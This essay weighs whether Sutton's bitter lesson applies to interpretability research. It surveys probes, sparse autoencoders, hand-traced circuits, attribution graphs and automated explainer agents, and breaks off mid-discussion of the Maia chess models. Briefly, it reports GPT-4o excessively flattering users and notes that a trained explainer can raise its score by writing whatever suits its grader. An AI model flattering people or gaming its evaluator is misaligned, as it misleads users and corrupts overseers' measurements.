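# Does the bitter lesson apply to interpretability when explanations must be understood by people?

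## What the bitter lesson says and what interpretability asks for

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence, general methods that can use growing amounts of computation outperform, over the long run, methods that researchers build from their own knowledge of a problem. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew this claim from seventy years of AI research. The essay has become a standard reference in arguments about where the field should put its effort.

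Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the training data. The people who ran the procedure can read every number without knowing what any of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers do, usually for someone who wants to trace an error or decide whether to trust a system. People who accept Sutton's history disagree about whether the bitter lesson applies to interpretability when a person must understand the explanation.

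### Sutton's essay

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, a generalised form of Moore's law. He writes that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. This assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. If the cost halves every two years, the same money buys eight times as much computation after six years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. Methods that can use the extra computation improve as it becomes available, while those that rely on their designers' knowledge improve little.

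Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through a massive number of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to program a human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy or how people played. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers first tried to avoid search by building in knowledge of the game, but programs succeeded once they searched at scale and learned, by playing against themselves, to estimate how good a position was.

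In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needs much more calculation. The statistical programs won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solids called generalized cylinders, or hand-designed image descriptors called SIFT features. Modern networks keep only convolution, in which one small filter passes over the whole image, and a few built-in invariances. Sutton credits these successes to search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation is added.

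Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers try to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher. Later the approach plateaus and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning. Sutton grants that researchers could in principle combine built-in knowledge with greater computation. But working on one leaves less time for the other, researchers grow attached to the approach they know, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of extra computation. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that one could always start from human knowledge and add the scalable methods afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He suggested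 that the reason is psychological, because people get locked in, but said he was speculating.

Chess supports the bitter lesson less clearly than Sutton's essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, notes that Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak but scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, taught itself from only the rules, which fits Sutton's claim well. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson gives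 little guidance on what will work best in the next decade. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) recounts that the strongest chess program is now Stockfish, which combines a conventional search engine with a small learned network.

Sutton's second and last point is that the actual contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries and building them into programs. Instead, they should build in only methods that let a program find and capture this complexity itself. He means this as advice on building agents, but it also matters to anyone who hopes for a simple description of a trained network.

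### A strong and a weak reading

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes two ways researchers have read the essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Rogers doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously hold the hard reading, since large language models still get facts wrong and confuse instructions with the rest of their input.

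Sutton does not seem to hold that view either. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about the company they founded, he says that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge as such. His own vision example supports this, since somebody had to design convolution.

For interpretability the two readings have very different consequences. If scale were enough, nobody would have to design methods of explanation at all. The weak reading asks for much less: among the methods that researchers might design, it favours those that get better as computation grows. It also allows exceptions. Nielsen mentions the factoring of whole numbers, where human insight into algorithms has achieved far more than faster hardware. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a branch of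 physics in which ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Nielsen concludes that the lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind, to be checked against results in each field. The dispute over interpretability concerns the weak reading. (Whether a language model, trained on human writing, itself counts as a method that relies on human knowledge is a further question, and Sutton has answered it both ways.)

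### What interpretability studies

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, for each piece of the text. This list is called an activation. Most interpretability work starts from activations, because the model processes the sentence entirely by turning one layer's activations into the next layer's.

A concept is a distinction that a person or a model uses to sort cases, such as French or not French, polite or rude. Researchers often assume that a concept inside a model corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers. To measure how far the activation (3, 4) extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8), we multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the result is high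 for French text and near zero for all other text, the direction is a candidate for the concept "French".

An ontology is the set of concepts used to describe something. A chess commentator describes a position by its pins, open files and weak squares. Deep Blue's 8,000 features form another ontology for the same board, which overlaps with the commentator's because chess experts contributed to it. A neural network's ontology comes from training and may overlap with ours a lot or a little.

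*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, describes two broad approaches. Researchers doing reverse engineering split a network into parts and try to work out what each part does, while those doing concept-based work start with a concept and look for where the network represents it.

The standard tool of concept-based work is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept that people have labelled. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects thousands of statements, labels each one true or false, runs them through the model and stores the activation x for each statement at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also correctly classifies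 statements outside the training set, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in that collection. This does not show that the model uses the information. And because people supply the labels, a probe can only detect concepts that somebody has already thought of.

Much reverse engineering has been done by hand. Typically, a researcher picks one behaviour, guesses which parts of the network produce it, tests the guess by switching those parts off or replacing their activations, and revises the explanation until it fits the results. This takes skilled people a lot of time for each behaviour, and Sharkey and colleagues treat automating it as one of the field's open problems.

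People want an explanation, whoever produces it, to be readable, so that a person can follow and use it, and faithful to what the model computes. A printout of every weight in a network is completely faithful but no use to a reader, while a readable account of the network may be false. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) describes a sceptical view that this conflict gets worse with size: as systems grow more complex, so do their faithful explanations, until people can't use them. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we designed, and that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty.

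### The sparse autoencoder

The single numbers in an activation make poor units of explanation, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, where every dictionary entry is a direction. For an activation x, its training minimises the loss

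L(x) = ‖x − (Df + c)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), where f = max(0, Ex + a).

The expression for f is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds a list of offsets a, and sets every negative result to zero, which leaves a list f with one number for each of the n dictionary entries. The decoder is Df + c. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions, and the decoder adds them up in the amounts given by f, plus a constant c. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, plus a penalty on the total activity in f, weighted by λ. Training adjusts E, a, D and c over a very large number of activations.

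Suppose the activation is again x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are the same three directions, a = (−4, −4, 0), c = (0, 0) and λ = 0.1. Then Ex = (3, 4, 5), adding a gives (−1, 0, 5), and the encoder's output is f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches x exactly, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The list f = (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild x exactly, using the first two directions, but its activity adds up to 7, so the penalty on activity gives it a higher loss of 0.7.

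It also introduces a small error. With f = (0, 0, 4.95) the copy is slightly off, but the loss falls to 0.4975 because the lower activity reduces the loss more than the copying error increases it. A higher λ makes descriptions shorter but less accurate, so the formula itself contains some tension between readability and faithfulness.

The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so training picks a direction for the third entry without naming it. A researcher then looks up the texts on which the entry is most active and, if they are mostly French, names it "French". Real autoencoders work on activations with thousands of numbers, and their dictionaries can have millions of entries, many more than a research team could name by hand.

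### The argument and the reply

One argument against interpretability based on the bitter lesson comes from sceptics who care whether the field helps to build better models. As Potts describes them, they say that interpretability research produces proposals that are highly customised and full of human knowledge, so simple systems at larger scale will overtake them. Potts denies that such proposals have to be customised. He gives the example of how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, keep track of word order. Researchers studied what the networks had learned, saw the limits of the original scheme, and found others that work on far longer texts.

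That dispute is related to the question here, which is what sort of method will produce the best explanations. The argument that the bitter lesson applies is as follows.

- A1. Hand-built analysis relies on human knowledge, since a researcher chooses the parts, forms the hypotheses and writes the explanation.
- A2. In the long run, methods that rely on human knowledge lose to general learned methods that can use more computation.
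- A3. Therefore hand-built analysis will lose to general learned methods of explaining networks.

The reply is that interpretability differs from chess or speech recognition in what it has to deliver.

- R1. An explanation must be in human concepts, because the people who need it could not otherwise understand it.
- R2. Computation does not supply human concepts.
- R3. Therefore interpretability is exempt from the bitter lesson.

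A2 extends the weak reading of Sutton's essay to interpretability, which the essay never mentions. The human contribution in A1 is the researcher's skill in analysis, whereas R1 concerns the vocabulary of the finished explanation, whoever or whatever did the analysis. According to R2, the concepts that make a learned system's findings intelligible to us have to come from people, however large the system becomes. The conclusions also differ in scope, since A3 is about one way of doing interpretability and R3 is about the whole field. Someone could therefore accept both A3 and R1, and expect machines to take over all of the analysis but still have to report it in terms that people know.

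## The case that learned methods will replace hand-built analysis

### Computation directed at explanation

Transluce, an independent non-profit laboratory that builds open tools for studying AI systems, expects learned methods to produce most explanations of networks. Its founders began their launch letter, written when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were current, with the problem of size. A network's activations fill megabytes, its possible behaviours multiply with every word added to a prompt, and its training data approach the scale of the internet. Yet the available methods depend on a great deal of manual labour by researchers.

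The founders propose to train AI agents that study this material and explain it to people. They compare the person to an explorer in a vast cavern and the agents to a team that maps it. The cavern's size is a problem for the explorer, but it helps the agents by giving them more data to train on. The founders write that this puts them "on the right side of the bitter lesson".

Training of this kind needs a way to score answers. In its later work the laboratory argues that most questions about a model are hard to answer but easy to check. For example, it is hard to describe what makes a neuron, a single unit of the network that produces one number in an activation, active. Researchers can check a description by asking a second language model to predict from it where the neuron will be active, then comparing the predictions with the real activity. They can check a claim that part of the network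 causes a behaviour by changing that part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. People have to set the question and the check only once, and then search and learning can produce as many answers as the computation allows. Researchers also have plenty of data. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons (80 layers of 28,672), which they can record over trillions of pieces of text.

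The laboratory has tried this on a small scale. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on descriptions that had scored well, and it outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger, as an explainer. But an explainer can raise its score by learning to write whatever suits the model that makes the predictions. The researchers think this probably happens to some degree, but when they checked some descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones did seem better.

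This argument is stronger than the bare analogy with chess and speech recognition because it gives a reason why explanation should follow the same course. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won. If a machine can check explanations as easily, an explainer can learn from its own attempts. People still have a role, because the laboratory's final test of an assistant is whether someone who has used it can correctly answer questions about the model. The laboratory lists the unreliability of human judgement among its unsolved problems.

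### Circuits traced by hand

The history of interpretability gives some idea of whether learned methods are replacing hand-built analysis. The early work was manual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of language networks one at a time. They found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to do so. From about 2020, researchers turned to circuits, which are groups of parts that together produce one behaviour.

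The best-known circuit in a language model consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. The model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in the circuit detect that one name occurs twice. Others keep later heads from attending to that name, and a last group copies the other name to the end of the sentence. People did all of the analysis, from choosing the behaviour and designing the tests to working out what each group did. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe the effort such studies take only loosely, as substantial time and the work of several researchers.

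Locating the circuit was the first step that researchers automated. In 2023 a program called ACDC tested which of a network's connections mattered to the behaviour and pruned the rest, and later programs replaced most of the tests with faster estimates. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that this automates only half of the job, because a researcher still has to find out what each part of the circuit does.

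Expert explanations are also less reliable than their reputation suggests, which lowers the standard that learned methods have to beat. Earlier researchers described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the piece of text just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues ran the model on 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous piece only 42% of the time.

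### Learned dictionaries and machine-written labels

Hand-traced circuits used parts defined by the network's designers, such as heads and neurons. Sparse autoencoders learn the units of analysis too, and by the middle of 2024 researchers had trained them on models with billions of parameters. A person still chooses the layer, the size of the dictionary and the penalty on activity, but finding each entry takes almost no human time. People still have to name the entries, and naming a million of them at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly forty years of full-time work.

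In 2023 researchers began using language models to describe neurons, showing a model the texts on which a neuron was most active and asking what they had in common. Once someone has written the instructions, each label takes almost no human time. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes such labels as useful for exploration but fragile, because they rest on little evidence and can fail on counterexamples.

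In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger criticizes sparse autoencoders for training only on the activations a network happens to produce, which he likens to doing science without experiments. He also thinks they are the wrong tool for finding a concept that a researcher can already state, because the data that define the concept would train a better detector directly.

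Geiger prefers a method in which a researcher writes down a small algorithm that the network might be using. Training then finds where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher thinks it adds the first two before the third. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If training has found where the network stores this sum, copying the activations there from the second run into the first should change the first answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Training searches for directions in activation space where many such swaps give the expected answer.

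His criticism gives little support to hand-built analysis as a whole, since the alternative is also a learned method and uses experiments that a computer can run by the thousand. But a person still has to come up with the algorithm. Geiger has been working on a further version in which a second network takes a plain-language description of the concept and picks the places to test, though he reports success only in a very simple setting.

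### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features to trace whole chains of computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They trained a substitute for some of the model's layers, with 30 million of these features in place of the neurons. A feature is much like an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For any one prompt, a program then calculates how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as its points and influences as the lines between them.

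Even after another program has removed the less important points, a graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines. People then read the texts on which each feature is active, label the feature, and group related features until they have a diagram simple enough to follow. Next, they suppress a group in the real model and check whether the effects match the diagram. The team tried several automatic ways of forming the groups, but none covered all the cases it needed. The team sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

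The model correctly completes one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose its rhyme only at the end of that line. Using learned units, they found a mechanism they had not thought to look for, which is a point in favour of methods that make few assumptions in advance.

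Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that understanding each circuit took a person a few hours, on prompts of only tens of words. If the failures took as long as the successes, each satisfying explanation took about four times that. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so this method could cover only a tiny sample of what they do. Anthropic (2025) released a free library in May of that year that lets anyone generate the graphs for open models, but people still explore them by hand on an interactive page.

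Attribution graphs are good evidence for Transluce's diagnosis. Computers produce them, so more computation means more graphs for people to read. Lindsey and colleagues nonetheless write that "Interpretability is ultimately a human project", and they count their interface for reading the graphs among their most important contributions, because they think the methods are useful only if people can understand and trust them. That is a reason for people to read the final diagram, but it leaves open who should sort the features into groups.

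### AI agents as interpretability researchers

By 2026, researchers were trying to get AI agents to do the explaining. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly runs tools, reads the results and decides what to do next.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent to improve machine-written labels. For each proposed label, it writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model, scores the label in seven ways and revises it where it did worst. In one case, the first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels correctly described the feature as responding to informal French. For another feature, no label was clearly the best fit, and the agent marked the feature as having several meanings. A companion agent finds features to study by comparing activity on different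 groups of texts. It can start from a request such as "find safety-relevant features".

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the agent could revise a label up to four times and the original was compared with every revision. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would still win about 80% of the time by chance. The French example is more convincing, because a reader can see what the first label missed.

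Explaining a circuit is harder than labelling a feature. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that human experts had already explained, along with the standard tools for experiments. The agent averaged 14 tool calls over four or five rounds for each component. For comparison, the same model received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Both versions came fairly close to the experts' explanations but didn't consistently match them, and the agent did only about as well as the single pass despite its extra experiments.

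The test had problems. When asked, the model could reproduce the published GPT-2 circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads. To see how much it relied on this, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed at first, then fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise. So the model did use the evidence, though it may have relied on memory as well. The scoring also counted agreement with published explanations as success, but the researchers found cases where the model's explanation was more accurate than the published one.

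Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small networks that other researchers had built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The networks had 163 relevant components, fewer than two each on average, and the agent was told in advance which ones they were. It had to work out what each component did, test its idea by intervening on the network, and infer the overall task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned 79% of the components to the correct role out of five, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the task in 83% of cases. Written descriptions of individual components were weaker, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

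The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. The agent also did fairly well on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Human researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the models may again have benefited from remembering it.

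These agents need very little human time to produce an explanation. Someone still has to check whether it is true, and the weak testing suggests that the models can't yet do this reliably. But scores of this kind go out of date quickly, and trouble with running code is the kind of weakness that tends to disappear as models improve.

### How far the field has followed Sutton's pattern

Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers build in their own knowledge, get good results, reach a plateau, and then lose to methods that scale. Hand-traced circuits fit the first two steps. Researchers used their own understanding to analyze small models and got explanations that no automatic method of the time could have produced.

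It is harder to say whether the field has reached the plateau. The analyses are still improving, but a shortage of human time limits them. Each short prompt takes a few hours to analyse, and the analysis succeeds on a quarter of prompts. Attribution graphs in 2025 explained behaviours in a far more capable model than GPT-2 small. A learned method searched for the units and people did the interpretation, a combination that Sutton grants is possible in principle but expects to turn out badly in practice.

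Automated methods have already taken over some parts of the work. Programs now locate circuits, training finds the units, and language models write more labels than any team of people could. Human labour is unlikely to return as the main method for any of these tasks. But nobody has yet shown that a machine explains whole mechanisms better than experts do. In chess, a match could settle whether the machine was better. Interpretability has instead used experts' explanations as the answer key, and a test scored that way can't show that a machine's explanation is better than theirs.

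The comparison by Haklay and colleagues is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether more computation gives better explanations of circuits, and it found no consistent improvement. This is a real problem for the view that more computation is enough. It matters less for the stronger view, because the agents of 2026 mostly automate hand-built analysis. They are general language models that follow a human research routine and use tools designed by human researchers. Transluce wants to train agents for the work. An explainer that has learned from millions of scored attempts might do much better than a general model with good instructions, as the small Llama explainer did. So far that result covers only descriptions of single neurons, which are easy to check. Extending it to circuits would require a similarly good check for explanations that involve many parts working together.

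### A different argument with the same name

The sceptics Potts describes use the bitter lesson to make a different argument, that AI models designed with the help of interpretability will lose to models that are simply scaled up. Someone who accepts this could still want explanations for safety, whether people or machines write them, and someone who rejects it could still expect machines to take over the explaining.

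In August 2025, Potts replied to this second argument mainly by pointing to how transformers keep track of word order. He argues that scaling up the original scheme, absolute positional encodings, would not have been enough, and that the researchers who replaced it built in no human knowledge of language. He also cites other cases, such as a 2013 method for tracing a vision network's decisions, which its inventors used to find the best image classifier of its time.

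These examples show that studying a network can lead to methods that scale better, so such study need not produce specialised designs. Whether they are successes for interpretability depends on how broadly one defines it. Potts says that interpretability guided the work on word order "in a broad sense". He also admits that when GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI found and fixed the problem, as far as the public knows, without analysing the model's internal mechanisms.

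The company Goodfire goes further and wants to use interpretability during training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on texts in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also picks up the pirate talk. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to split each change that training would make to the model into labelled parts, then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. Simply deleting the directions that represent pirate talk fails because the model learns the habit in another way, but Goodfire reports that other techniques work for fairly simple behaviours.

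Goodfire denies that this amounts to writing human rules into a network. People, or a language model that follows written principles, choose which lessons the model should take from its data, and the model learns them through ordinary training. The company argues that it is putting more computation into the most general part of the process, so it expects a much better return from scaling. This is a fair reading of Sutton, who objects to building in the contents of a mind but not to better ways of learning. But the better return is still a forecast, made by a venture-funded company whose business is interpretability. The two replies are also not entirely independent. Potts wrote his for a meeting that Goodfire organised with Anthropic, and Goodfire thanks him for comments on its essay.

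Goodfire acknowledges that its plan is limited by its ability to interpret models. During training, the method needs a label for every part of the model that a training example would change. People could never write these labels fast enough, so Goodfire uses machine-written ones. Its answer to the second argument therefore works only if the first argument is right that machines can label well enough to replace people.

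## The case that explanations in human concepts are an exception

The reply to the bitter lesson rests on the claims that an explanation must be in human concepts (R1) and that computation does not supply them (R2). Two premises support R1. An explanation's quality depends on its audience, and that audience's attention and memory do not grow with computation. The premise for R2 is that a loss defined only on the network does not select human concepts. All three premises are fairly strong, but they support a narrower conclusion than R3, which exempts the whole field from the lesson.

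### Explanations have an audience

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Two people can therefore need different explanations of the same computation. For the model that completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", someone who wonders why it didn't answer "Sacramento" needs to hear about the features for Texas, while someone who expected "Houston" needs to hear about the features for capitals.

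People also expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes from a list that may be endless. Most people would explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by a faulty seal, although it was only a likely cause. They would leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, a certain cause, because everybody already knows about it. Miller concludes that truth is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. He regards explainable AI as a problem of interaction between people and machines, and says the solution is "not just 'more AI'". He also warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps anyone else.

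This premise has two weaknesses. First, Miller's survey is mainly about everyday explanations of single events, which he distinguishes from scientific explanations of general relationships. A researcher studying a circuit is closer to a biologist than to a customer asking why a bank refused a loan. Second, biologists learn new concepts all the time, so R1 can't mean that an explanation must use only the concepts its reader already has.

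The other weakness is that what people like in an explanation can conflict with the truth. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants had to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. They tended to choose the single disease unless the combination was much more likely. A system that learned to please such readers would oversimplify. It seems better to use people's preferences only to choose among explanations that are true of the network.

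This leaves open whether a person or a learned method should produce the explanation. If an explanation's quality depends on its audience, a method that has no information about the audience will do badly. But a learned method could get that information during training, as a human explainer does in conversation.

### Human attention stays the same

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or 6,000 descriptions of dictionary entries at 20 words each. Reading the descriptions for a dictionary with a million entries would take about 167 working days. As computation gets cheaper, the same money will buy more descriptions, but the reader will still get through only 6,000 a day and will not remember most of them.

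Miller also describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on how much explanation people want. Participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender but took a lot of effort to follow. Complete explanations with some errors seemed to offer a better balance of understanding and effort, though they reduced trust. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. The researchers advised designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm the user. Miller points out that the first two aims conflict with the third.

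Extra computation can improve an explanation without making it longer. If a reader has time for 200 words, a computer can compare a million candidate explanations of that length instead of a hundred, and deliver the one that best predicts the network's behaviour. This search is more useful when attention is scarce. Readers can also ask follow-up questions, so they don't need to take in everything at once. These points weaken an argument that a defender of the exemption could make, that extra computation soon stops helping because a reader can't use a longer explanation the way a chess program can use a deeper search.

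Some behaviours may have no accurate explanation in 200 words. If Sutton is right that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, this will be common, and even the best short explanation will leave out a lot. But people who write explanations by hand face the same limit, so the limit is no reason to prefer people to machines.

### Four clusters and four words

The third premise is the most important because it is the only one about what training can find. A small example proves this premise for one common kind of loss.

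Suppose a network's activations fall into four clusters, one each from French texts, recipes, football reports and contracts. An encoder replaces each activation with one of four English words: "French", "cookery", "football" or "law". A decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that word alone. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, which is also the first term of a sparse autoencoder's loss.

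Let μₖ be the centre of cluster k, meaning the average of its activations, and let w(k) be the word that the encoder uses for that cluster. Each cluster has its own word. When the decoder receives w(k), its best response is to output μₖ, because the average minimises the squared distance. An activation x from cluster k then has the error

‖x − μₖ‖².

The word w(k) does not appear in this formula, so the average error is the same for all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of assigning the words.

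For instance, suppose the French cluster has its centre at (4, 0) and one French text has the activation (4.1, 0.2). If the encoder writes "French", the decoder outputs (4, 0), and the error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Now suppose the encoder and decoder have learned to swap the words "French" and "law". The encoder writes "law" for the French text, the decoder turns "law" into (4, 0), and the error is still 0.05. But a person who reads "law" will think the text is a contract.

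Only one of the 24 assignments gives every word its English meaning. Six get two words right, eight get one right, and nine get none. If nothing else distinguishes the assignments, the result depends on the random numbers that training starts with, so the chance of getting all four words right is about 4%. With ten clusters and ten words there are 3,628,800 assignments, and the chance is less than one in three million.

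More data would locate the centres more precisely, and a larger encoder might sort difficult activations better. Either improvement would reduce the error equally for all 24 assignments, so they would remain tied no matter how much computation was used.

The example assumes that the network's clusters match categories people use, but they may not. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If a cluster contained fish and fingers together, neither "fish" nor "fingers" would describe it accurately. A sparse autoencoder's penalty on activity doesn't solve this problem, because it favours descriptions with little total activity whether or not a person would recognise the directions they use.

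### What could break the tie

Labels are the most obvious solution. If a person labels one French text, only six of the 24 possible assignments remain. Labeling a recipe leaves two, and labeling a football report leaves one, because "law" must then belong to the last cluster. Choosing one assignment out of 24 takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. For a million clusters and a million names, it takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. That is very little compared with the information that goes into training a network, but people would still need many years to provide it one label at a time.

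Text that people have already written is a source that is easier to obtain. A language model trained on such text can estimate how well each word describes a cluster's texts. Suppose it gives the right word a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three words 0.1. For every cluster, we can then add −ln p to the loss, where p is the model's probability for the word that the encoder uses. The right assignment adds 4 × 0.36 ≈ 1.4. Swapping two words adds 2 × 0.36 + 2 × 2.30 ≈ 5.3, and every other wrong assignment adds more. Training now favors using the words correctly. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions and back, are built on language models, so they start with a similar bias.

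The third possibility is to match clusters to words by comparing the distances within each group. Four clusters have six distances between them. We can also estimate the six distances between the meanings of four words by comparing the contexts in which people use them. If the six distances are all different and follow the same pattern for clusters and words, only one assignment of words to clusters fits. If the clusters form a square, eight assignments fit equally well. This method needs no labels, but it works only if the network organises its concepts much as people do, for which there is some evidence.

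All three solutions use information about people, so R2 is correct if it means computation on the network alone can't supply human concepts. But general learned methods are good at using human text, and they usually get better at it with scale. Computation can therefore help a great deal once it has human data.

### Human moves in chess

The chess researchers' complaint that people don't play by brute force was true, but it had no bearing on Deep Blue's match, because checkmate wins the game however a program chooses its moves. Explanation may be different, because an explanation that no person can follow has partly failed. Some resemblance to human thinking may therefore be part of what counts as success.

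Chess researchers have since tested what happens when the goal is to play like a human. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tried to predict the move a human would play instead of finding the move that should be played. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine groups by the players' skill, with about 500,000 test positions in each.

The researchers first tried Stockfish, which at the time scored positions by rules that human experts had written. The usual way to make it play like a weaker person was to limit how far it searched ahead. This didn't work, because at almost every skill level the strongest version they tested was the best at predicting human moves. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had learned by playing against itself, and it predicted human moves better than these versions of Stockfish. Both were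 much less accurate than Maia, which used the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games. The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, and each was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from.

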